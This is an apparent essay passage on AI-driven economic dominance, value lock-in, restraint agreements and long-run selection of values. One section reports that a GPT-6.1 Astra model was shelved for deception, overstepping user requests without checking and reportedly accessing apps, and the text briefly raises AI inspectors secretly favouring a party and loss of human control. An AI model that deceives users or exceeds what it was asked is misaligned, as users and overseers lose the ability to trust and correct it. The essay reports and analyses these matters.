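The 51% figure depends on how often the runs include an intelligence explosion, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of dominance. Sytsma chose the parameter a at random from −0.30 to 0.50, a range that produces an explosion in about five eighths of all runs. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with an explosion, 1,942 (about 78%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 of the roughly 1,500 without one (about 5%). Someone who accepted the other ranges but thought an intelligence explosion had a 10% chance of happening would get a 13% chance of a 100-fold gap.

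Sytsma acknowledges that the other ranges are also partly guesses. There is no historical evidence for β or ρ, so Sytsma let each vary between 0 and 1. The model also leaves out alliances, the chance that people lose control of AI, and explicit trade, which was central to Davidson's argument. Sytsma concludes that dominance is neither inevitable nor necessarily permanent.

The model is more useful for comparing responses. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader is five times richer, then tries to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. Without an intelligence explosion, a strong version of this policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of runs. With an explosion, it did so in only 12%, although acting earlier helped.

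### What rivals could do about it

Davidson deliberately leaves out military attack. This is a large omission, because a follower that couldn't compete economically might still be able to fight.

A country with nuclear weapons can deter much richer ones, as North Korea does. Even with 99% of world output, the United States couldn't safely dominate Russia if Russia could still destroy American cities.

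A power with a large enough technological lead might eventually build defences against nuclear missiles, or move so much of its industry into space that an attack on Earth couldn't stop it. But this would take time, and rivals would anticipate it. A government that expected to become powerless in five years would have a strong reason to threaten war now, or to demand a share of the technology in exchange for peace. That threat might deter the leader from trying to outgrow its rivals, or it might lead to a war that decides who dominates.

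### Turning a lead into a permanent advantage

Resources in space could make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals combined. Davidson suggests a country could claim these resources while it was temporarily ahead.

In the earlier example, A produces 93% of world output after 16 years, and B reaches the same level of technology about eight years later. If A has claimed 93% of the solar system's energy by then and can hold it, B can use the remaining 7% as efficiently as A but will always have less energy.

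A country might also take a larger share of resources than its share of the economy. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the solar system, or whether rivals would resist and keep their 40%. The outcome may depend on who can reach space. A Forethought podcast with the researcher Avi Parrack discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could use this lead to keep rivals out of space. Launch capacity would be a much more direct advantage than a large economy, though rivals could build rockets too if nobody stopped them. Keeping what a country claimed would also depend on how easy it is to defend territory in space.

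### How a dominant power could fix its goals

Past rulers couldn't control the distant future even when they had no serious rivals nearby. They died, their successors wanted other things, and officials reinterpreted their laws. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these limits.

They call a feature of the world locked in if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay the same. If a government could no longer lose power but kept changing its policies, its values might still be locked in.

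The philosopher William MacAskill describes how this could work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power writes a constitution in as much detail as it likes, trains an AI system to understand and enforce it, and makes every military and police robot obey that system. The enforcers prevent anyone from building robots with other loyalties. They don't grow old, and if learning gradually changes their goals, the original system can check them. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison what a clause of the US Constitution meant instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

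Exact copying makes the original very hard to lose. Suppose each storage site has a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year, independently of the others, and the surviving sites replace lost copies at the end of the year. A single copy would last about 100 years on average. With five copies, the chance of losing them all in any given year is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion, so the chance over a million years is about one in 10,000. But a war or a shared design flaw could destroy all five at once, so the enforcers must also be able to prevent attacks.

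The scheme therefore depends on two large assumptions. The first is that developers can give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, because a perfect copy of a system with the wrong goals would preserve the mistake. The second is that no outside power can interfere. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power, so they explain how dominance could last rather than how anyone would achieve it.

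### MacAskill's other routes to a lasting result

MacAskill thinks a dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after human-level AI, but that the future could become much more predictable even if none does. A country that could defend itself indefinitely might make its own constitution permanent and keep its share of world power. Several countries could also have their AI systems enforce a treaty between them.

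Leaders might live indefinitely or leave copies of themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Leaders could also design the next generation. If most future beings are AI systems whose desires are chosen by their makers, a dictator wouldn't need to spy on the population, because it would already approve of the regime. People could also alter their own minds so that their political or religious beliefs never changed.

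Competition could still influence which of these things happened. A country whose leaders refused to design loyal citizens might fall behind one whose leaders were willing to. But once nobody could challenge the winner, its values could last even if they were inefficient, unlike the practices of a firm that has to compete for customers.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Events in the next few decades would therefore settle a substantial part of how well things go, but the standard deviation, the square root of the variance and a more intuitive measure of spread, would fall by only about 18%. The estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model, and MacAskill isn't confident that the events behind it will happen.

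### Would democracies allow it?

Goldstein and Salib object to the assumption of an unchallenged institution. They point out that nothing in history has had the complete military and economic dominance that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Liberal democracies are built to prevent such dominance through regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights. Goldstein and Salib ask why people who benefit from this system would agree to one permanent authority, when contracts, laws and elections already let them make less drastic deals that are easier to change.

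History is good evidence that dominance is difficult, since many empires tried and failed to achieve it. But it is weaker evidence about a world where growth speeds up with size. When economies doubled every 30 years or more, a rival ten years behind was still fairly close. If they doubled every year, a rival ten years behind would have an economy about 1,000 times smaller.

Democracy is a better safeguard against a takeover within a country than against one country dominating others. Elections and courts can stop a president from taking over the United States, but they don't limit the American share of world output. Voters might even welcome a larger share. Democracy could still make dominance less likely indirectly, because companies that want to sell abroad can lobby and sue to keep trade open. Davidson similarly notes that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies.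 These obstacles would be weaker for a bloc of democracies that wanted to exclude only authoritarian countries, and weaker still for a dictatorship.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that those who first seize resources don't necessarily keep them. Standard Oil and US Steel had enormous early advantages, but neither dominates world markets today. Markets can move resources to people who use them better, and governments can break up companies that become too powerful, as the US government did with Standard Oil. This is a reasonable reply to fears about the first company to mine an asteroid, but it is much less reassuring about a dominant power, because no government would be strong enough to break up a state that controlled the solar system. Such a state could sell resources to others but refuse to sell anything that threatened its position.

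The growth argument seems to show that dominance is possible, but not that competition is likely to produce it. The leader would need AI that kept accelerating its growth, and would have to keep that AI from rivals and avoid a nuclear war for years. Even in Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, those that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average. Rivals would have much of that decade to copy the technology, form alliances or threaten war, and the leader's voters would have several chances to change their government.

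## Can law and agreement hold competition back?

Rivals who can't dominate one another could still agree to compete less, and a government can restrict its own firms, as it does with pollution. Whether either would work for AI depends partly on whether people can refuse a useful technology at all, which is an older debate.

### Is the future of AI already written?

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argues in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) that law and agreement can't hold competition back. The essay holds that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives, so people can speed up full automation or leave it to others, but they can't prevent it. Mechanize's founders include Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

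The main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies when they met in 1519.

Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya built a nearly straight road more than 60 miles long but had no wagons to use on it. Simultaneous invention shows that a technology rarely depends on one inventor, but not that every society must adopt it.

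Mechanize also makes a narrower argument, which builds on its founders' earlier view that AI is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job for a similar price, but nuclear weapons had no substitute. Drago objects that this argument makes the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can say that any technology people refused wasn't decisive. The objection is fair if nobody measures a technology's advantage over its substitutes, but we can at least try to measure it.

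Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power while they were still too expensive to compete, and renewables now supply about a third of the world's electricity (Drago says close to half, which is too high). But renewables spread this far because they became cheap, so the example shows that early investment can change which technology wins, not that people can keep resisting a technology once it has won.

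Drago, who also co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, wants something similar for AI, with tools that help people work and can compete with systems that replace them. Investors would have to back these tools while ordinary people still had money to buy them. Drago also hopes that talented researchers will refuse to work on full automation, but they will have less influence as AI does more of the research.

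Even if Mechanize is right about what will happen, the result might not be good. Keller's *Water Above the Ocean* accepts much of Mechanize's determinism but points out that its essay spends only a paragraph and a half on why a fully automated world would be desirable. If full automation is unavoidable and almost nobody would have chosen it, it is an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense.

### Technologies that people didn't pursue

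Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, refused or abandoned a technology. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes some of them. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

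Maas thinks we underestimate restraint because we forget the weapons that nobody built. This is probably true, but we can't use a list of successful refusals to estimate how often refusal succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Some of the technologies on the list may also have failed because they weren't good enough. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave the cars a short range.

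Many of the examples come from preindustrial societies. Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that we shouldn't dismiss them, because nobody has found a principled line between "technological" civilisations and the rest. I find this persuasive as an argument about what people can invent. It is less useful for judging competition, because many of those societies had few rivals within reach. Drago writes that some societies never formed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them. Drago's claim supports Dafoe's theory that rivalry forces technologies on people, as much as it counts against Mechanize.

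### How much did people give up?

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value people gave up in three cases. One is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. Another is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner.

| Technology | Estimated value given up |
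|---|---|
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total |

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so nuclear power is at most about 0.01% of that. This fits Mechanize's claim that nuclear power was easy to give up. The other two estimates are about a thousand times larger, which seems to refute the claim that people can't resist a big enough prize.

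But hardly anyone would have fallen behind a rival by resisting. If one country cooled the climate, most of the benefit would go to others, and a country that declined would lose nothing relative to its neighbours. Boards that approve medical trials are blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit for the lives a faster vaccine saves. Restraint seems to depend less on a technology's total value than on how much of that value a rival could capture.

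Rivals had even less to gain from human cloning. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf quotes the physicist Richard Seed, who insisted in 1998 that cloning was inevitable: "If I don't do it, someone else will." Nearly thirty years later, nobody has publicly shown a cloned baby. But a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up, and they might not choose to become scientists. The case shows that confident predictions of inevitability can fail, but it is weak evidence about technologies that would bring benefits within a year.

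Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they give their owners a large advantage. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that only about ten countries have them. Many others could build them but rely on allies for protection instead and accept international inspections. Restraint has limited the number of owners, but the main powers haven't disarmed. A similar outcome for AI would leave the most powerful states competing with each other.

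AI would give rivals a lot to capture, since a country that refused it could fall further behind every year.

### What makes restraint last

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country eventually joined, and production fell by about 99%. Chemical companies could make substitutes at a reasonable cost. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid for poorer ones to switch.

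Cheating could also be detected from far away, because CFCs mix into the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. The agreement survived several years of cheating because a few factories could damage the ozone layer only slowly, whereas several years of secret AI development could give the cheater a lead that nobody could reverse.

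Agreements can also work without government enforcement. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who used to fight over the best places to set their nets. After years of experiment, they listed the fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved one spot east, and after January the boats moved back west, so everyone got a turn at the best places. Anyone who took another boat's spot would find its rightful user there, ready to defend the day's catch, so monitoring took almost no extra effort. At Bodrum, further up the coast, newcomers with bigger boats kept arriving, and the fishers never reached a similar agreement.

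AI developers are more like the fishers at Bodrum, because new companies can enter and the developers don't all answer to the same government. Maas acknowledges that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Abandoned technologies often needed long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, and a single institution often controlled them. Many companies build AI, and they sell each generation of models.

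Governments could monitor computing power, since large data centres are hard to hide and few companies make the best chips. But a limit on chips would have to get stricter as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given model halved each year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,000 after five years to keep blocking that model.

### Why agreements fail

Rivals sometimes fail to agree even though conflict wastes resources they could share. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons: each side has private information, and neither can commit to keeping its promises.

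Suppose countries A and B both want something worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning it. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

Now suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. A expects 70 from a war, but B thinks the odds are even and won't offer more than 60. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then build a defence against it. A could also claim to have a weapon that doesn't exist, so B has good reason to doubt any claim A makes without proof.

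Commitment can fail even if neither side has a secret. Suppose both sides know that in five years A would have a 90% chance of winning a war. B could then expect to gain nothing by fighting, so A could demand almost everything, whatever it had promised earlier. B might therefore prefer to fight now for an expected 40. Rivals in an AI race could face this problem if one of them expected a sudden jump in ability.

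An agreement to slow AI down also depends on how quickly others detect cheating. Suppose a company gains 5 a month by secretly continuing its research and loses 30 when the others find out and the agreement collapses. The company comes out ahead only if it hides the research for more than six months. If AI doubles the speed of research, so that the company gains 10 a month, it comes out ahead after three months. Inspectors would then have to detect cheating in half the time to deter it as well as before.

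AI could help inspectors check whether companies keep the rules. Goldstein and Salib expect it to make fraud easier to detect, compliance cheaper to monitor and contracts more credible. An AI inspector could, in principle, read a company's private records, report only whether the company had complied, and then delete them from its memory. This would reduce the problem of private information without revealing secrets to a rival. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that better verification would make a halt to AI development less disruptive, because governments could let more harmless computing continue.

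AI could also make bargaining cheaper. Suppose a factory earns 50 from a process that does 80 of damage to 10,000 residents. The residents could pay the factory 60 to stop, and both sides would be better off, but organising the residents might cost more than the 20 they would gain. AI agents could negotiate for all of them at almost no cost. Goldstein and Salib cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that, if bargaining were free and everyone had perfect information, people would reach an efficient deal whoever held the legal rights at the start.

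Free bargaining wouldn't provide perfect information, though. Each resident could tell their agent to understate how much they valued clean air, hoping others would pay more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation secret, and it's uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens unless an outsider subsidizes it. The theorem holds however fast the agents are. The deals also need a court to enforce them, which rival states don't have.

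The same technology could produce false records and coach companies to pass inspections. Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector, which might secretly favor one of them. Whether AI helps agreements overall probably depends on whether inspectors can examine physical things, such as chips and electricity use, which are harder to fake than documents.

### The case for markets under democracy

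Goldstein and Salib think that people who worry about the long-run future underestimate ordinary liberal institutions. Markets gather information that no planner has, move resources to those who will pay most for them, and reward invention. They also fail, for example when monopolies overcharge or factories pollute, but elected governments can correct these failures with taxes, liability law and antitrust cases.

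Selectorate theory holds that leaders spend money on whoever keeps them in power, which would explain why elected leaders fund things that benefit the whole public. Suppose the leader of a country of a million people has $100 million, enough to build a water system worth $1,000 to each person. A dictator who needs only 1,000 supporters can instead give each of them $100,000, which they will prefer. An elected leader who needs half a million voters could give each of them only about $200, so the water system wins more votes.

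Voters also don't need to know the best policy in advance, as long as they notice when things are going badly and remove the government.

The paper's main historical comparison is with Karl Marx. Marx saw real problems in early industrial society, such as pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth, and predicted they would lead to a crisis. According to Goldstein and Salib, Marx "could not solve for the equilibrium", meaning he didn't foresee how institutions would respond. Today wages are far higher, and democracies have built welfare states.

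The dates make the comparison less reassuring. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. About one man in five could vote after the reform of 1832, and most working-class men in Britain could not vote until 1867 or later. Most people who entered the mills as children in 1800 died before the correction arrived. Some of the correction was also motivated by fear. Bismarck introduced health insurance in Germany in 1883 partly to weaken the socialists, so pressure from Marx's followers helped prevent the crisis he had predicted.

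Britain did sometimes restrain its industry. In 1847, Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. Mill owners warned that foreign competitors would take their markets, but British textile exports kept growing. This fits the other cases, because shorter hours gave foreign rivals only a modest advantage.

Faster growth would leave governments less time to respond to problems. If it takes five years to notice a problem and pass a law, an economy growing at 2% a year will be 10% larger by the time the law takes effect. At 30% growth, it will be 3.7 times its original size, and the law may apply to an industry that has already changed completely. Trial and error also fails when a mistake can't be reversed, as with a coup or a permanent loss of control over AI.

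Democracy gives leaders an incentive to provide public goods at home, but no electorate covers all the competing countries. A country that pays for a safety rule may get only a small part of the benefit, so its voters have a reason to reject the rule even though the world would gain.

Goldstein and Salib would not want law to hold competition back for very long. They criticise proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend centuries deciding what it values before making irreversible choices. At 3% growth, the economy would be about 360 times larger after 200 years, so a government would have to block even modest growth to keep society from changing. But they admit that liberal institutions may need radical changes. If every AI system could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election, so they suggest capping AI's share of the vote or denying the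 vote to systems that simply do what their owners want.

### What happened in 2026

There is some recent evidence from the AI industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in a safety policy published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of things it would do whatever its rivals did, and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry.

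Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

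This is the clearest example in the 2026 record of competition overriding a promise. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while staying competitive, including filters against chemical and biological weapons, but dropped the promise that could have made it fall behind its rivals. However, the promise was voluntary and bound only one company, so its failure doesn't show that a law binding every company would also fail.

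OpenAI showed more restraint in September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

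Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably did OpenAI little commercial harm. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Customers also don't want an agent that deceives them, so cancelling may have made commercial sense anyway. The decision showed real restraint, but we can't infer from it what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to take its customers. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one making it.

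Companies that try to slow AI development together may face legal challenges. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The suit may fail, but the threat of more suits could discourage cooperation. Antitrust law, a political institution, helps keep competition going here, and the government could change that by granting the waiver.

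State laws are the best evidence that voluntary restraint can become compulsory. Anthropic says other companies adopted policies like its own within months, and that these helped inform laws in California and New York. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as The Paypers reported in November. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

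These laws require companies to disclose risks but don't set a general limit on how capable a model can be. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2% of what a covered developer takes in each year. I consider the laws a modest restraint because they take away little competitive advantage, but they could provide the monitoring that a stricter law would need.

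The talks between the United States and China matter more, because no American law can bind a Chinese developer. Axios reported in September that the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has given up an advantage yet, so the talks don't show that agreements can restrain competition. A promise to keep humans involved would also be harder to verify than a ban on CFCs, since an officer who approves every AI recommendation within a second would appear to comply.

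## If competition went on for a very long time, what would it favour?

To prevent selection, a treaty between rivals has to last as long as their rivalry. If governments restrained AI for a century and then fell out, selection would start again, and over long enough periods even a tiny advantage is decisive. If a group grew 0.01 percentage points a year faster than the rest, its share of the total would rise from 1% to half in about 46,000 years. On that timescale, which traits selection favours matters far more than how fast it acts.

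### Colonists who never settle down

One of the bleakest answers comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists spreading between the stars. A ship lands at a star system, its crew found a colony, and the colony grows until it can launch ships of its own. He assumed that colonists differ in what they want, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever arrives first gets them.

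Suppose most colonists take 20 years to travel 10 light years to a new star, then spend 80 years building a pleasant society before they launch more ships. They advance 10 light years a century. A breakaway group stays at each star for only 30 years, so it advances twice as fast. After 10,000 years the breakaway group has spread 2,000 light years from home and the others 1,000, so the region the others have reached is an eighth of the volume. A third group that stayed for 20 years would overtake them both.

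Hanson worked out where this stops. If a colony launches N ships and one in A arrives safely, it founds N/A new colonies. When N/A is above 1, colonists at the front can leave a little earlier, with fewer ships, and still not die out. Those who do so pull ahead. The front settles at the highest speed for which N/A = 1, where each colony puts everything it has into ships and all but one of them are lost. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

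The resources left behind by the first wave weaken the argument if we read it as a prediction that nothing else survives. Hanson acknowledged that slower colonists with different preferences might follow and use them. By his figures, a second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half as much space. Wei Dai asked in an email whether the pressure would apply only at the borders. Hanson wrote in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but that it would take a model to find out.

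The length of each journey also affects how much selection can occur. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Colonists who jumped much further at a time would go through only a few generations. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

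### Work without play, or without anyone there

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described how competition could remove what we value without anyone leaving Earth. He imagined a society of uploads, human minds copied into software. An upload that needs to do its accounts can hire a specialised arithmetic module instead of using its own skills. Later it hires modules for language, and finally for decisions about its own life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose out to cheaper rivals. The economy could end up enormously productive but contain no conscious beings.

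In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do only dull work. Humour, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help software earn enough to pay for its electricity.

Bostrom considered the hope that such things would survive as displays of quality, as the peacock's tail has. One problem is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which software doesn't need because it can copy itself. Another is that an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays, just as a bank checks a borrower's statements rather than their watch.

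Bostrom did not claim that either scenario would happen. For example, the modules might work well only in combinations that resemble a human mind. The paper argues that we have no good reason to be confident either way. It also argues that past progress is weak evidence, because even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, we would still find ourselves on one where it had gone well.

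### Why today's wealth might not last

Two centuries of rising living standards may be compatible with these scenarios. Assadi cites a 2009 argument by Hanson that modern wealth may be a brief exception between two long periods of living at subsistence, with just enough to survive. Tomasik reports in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) that Hanson calls this exception the "dream time", when people can act on impulses that evolution has not yet shaped to fit their circumstances.

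Economic growth can't continue forever. At 2% a year, output would be about 10^86 times larger after 10,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Once output stops growing, further population growth makes the average person poorer. If population grew by just 0.1% a year, average income would fall to about 1/22,000 of its starting level over another 10,000 years, so it would reach subsistence level long before then.

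Birth rates are now low in most rich countries, but Bostrom thought this was temporary, because people who want large families leave more descendants. If one person in 1,000 belonged to a culture that grew by 1% a year and passed on its customs perfectly, while everyone else only replaced themselves, that culture would make up half the population in about 700 years.

Uploads could reach that point much sooner, since Bostrom thought their numbers might double in days. If the number of uploads doubled every week and the economy doubled every month, average income would fall to about a trillionth of its starting level within a year. In practice, uploads would stop copying themselves once they couldn't pay for the computing power. A government could prevent the fall by limiting copying, but it would have to enforce the limit on everyone, and rival governments might gain from not having one.

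### Compete now, enjoy it later

According to Assadi, the main reply originated with Carl Shulman in 2012 and the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2013. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argued that selection doesn't favour selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, needs to survive and gain resources first.

Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would fall behind if it stopped at every star to make people happy, but it could expand almost as fast as its rival and wait to create happy people until there was nothing left to claim. Its ships would need to carry a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion and leave them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years.

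Christiano explains why selection hasn't already favoured patience. Animals mostly don't make long-term plans, so evolution gave them direct urges to eat and breed. People do plan, but they can't copy their values into their children. A charitable foundation has the same problem, because it has to hire staff who bring their own values. AI systems might be able to plan over long periods and pass their values on exactly. Selection would then favour patience, and the people with the most influence in a thousand years would be those who care today about what happens then.

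Patient people can want very different things. Christiano expected the long-term part of human values to be mostly altruistic, and guessed that a mixture of everyone's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than Christiano's own, but probably not a thousand times worse. This step is much weaker than the first. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) points out that religious and political fanatics can care about the distant future too.

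Crawford modelled a population in which 1% are patient altruists who share Christiano's values, 0.2% are fanatics and the rest care mainly about the present. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and everyone else at 1. The altruists rise to just over 20% of the population, then decline as the fanatics take over, and are back to about 1% by the 20th step. Crawford doesn't think any group would keep such an advantage forever, so the model shows what could happen rather than what is likely.

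Tomasik doubts that patience would be much of an advantage. Corporations and rich families already plan well enough to hold on to power, and thinking about the next million years may not help anyone displace them. If AI companies become powerful, for example, selfish investors can buy their shares as easily as altruists can. Selfish people who expect to live for billions of years would also be patient. Tomasik finds it plausible that altruism would survive, but expects it to remain a minority value.

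### What the mathematics of markets says

Blume and Easley (2006) proved a related result about traders in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* In economies with complete markets, where people can buy or sell a claim on every possible future event, a trader's long-run survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. If everyone's beliefs are equally accurate, the most patient traders end up with nearly everything. It makes no difference what else the traders want, which is very close to Christiano's claim.

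Suppose two traders have equal wealth, counting the value of their future earnings. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, β, which is the weight a person gives to next year relative to this year. The patient trader has a β of 0.98 and the impatient one 0.95. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a trader's satisfaction, it is best to spend a fraction 1 − β of one's wealth each year, so the patient trader spends 2% and the impatient one 5%. They hold the same beliefs, so they make the same investments and earn the same returns. After t years, the ratio of their wealth is

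(0.98/0.95)^t.

| Years | Patient trader's share of wealth | Patient trader's share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 29% |
| 50 | 83% | 65% |
| 100 | 96% | 90% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The patient trader consumes less than the other for nearly 30 years and more from then on.

Patience can also make up for a moderate mistake. Suppose the traders can bet on a fair coin each year, and the patient one believes that heads has probability q. The mistake costs

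D = ½ ln(0.5/q) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − q)),

and the trader with the higher value of ln β − D wins in the long run. The impatient trader, who knows that the coin is fair, scores −0.051. If the patient trader thinks heads has a 60% chance, they score −0.041 and still win. At 70% they score −0.107 and eventually lose almost everything.

The result fails if markets are incomplete, because the traders' other preferences can then affect who survives, as Blume and Easley showed. For instance, if nobody sells insurance against some disaster, a trader who wrongly expects it may save more than a better-informed rival and outlast them. Real markets are incomplete. In the theorem, the impatient trader ends up with almost nothing because they have sold nearly all their future earnings, but workers can't sell their future wages in this way, and bankruptcy law lets them escape many of their debts.

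Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, also assume that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits. If the economy can grow forever, a trader's appetite for more consumption matters as well as patience. A trader's consumption then grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/γ, where r is the interest rate, ρ is the trader's impatience and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If r is 8%, a patient trader who is easily satisfied, with a ρ of 2% and a γ of 4, increases consumption by 1.5% a year. A less patient trader with a ρ of 3% and a γ of 1 increases it by 5% a year and comes to dominate.

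Very long competition might favour Christiano's altruists, who think that twice as many happy people are twice as good and so always want more resources. It would equally favour anyone who wants to fill the universe with copies of themselves.

### Can values survive the wait?

The strategy of competing now and enjoying the results later works only if saving is cheap, property is secure, and holding a particular set of values doesn't slow anyone down. The theorem assumes secure property and fixed preferences, both of which Bostrom had already questioned in 2004. More productive rivals could rob the savers by force or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. The savers' values could change while they waited. And if a million people all want good lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave the saving to the others.

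It is still unclear whether holding certain values is a competitive disadvantage. Optimists expect advanced AI systems to copy themselves exactly and to design successors that have the same values. Competition would then stop changing values, and the mix at that point would persist.

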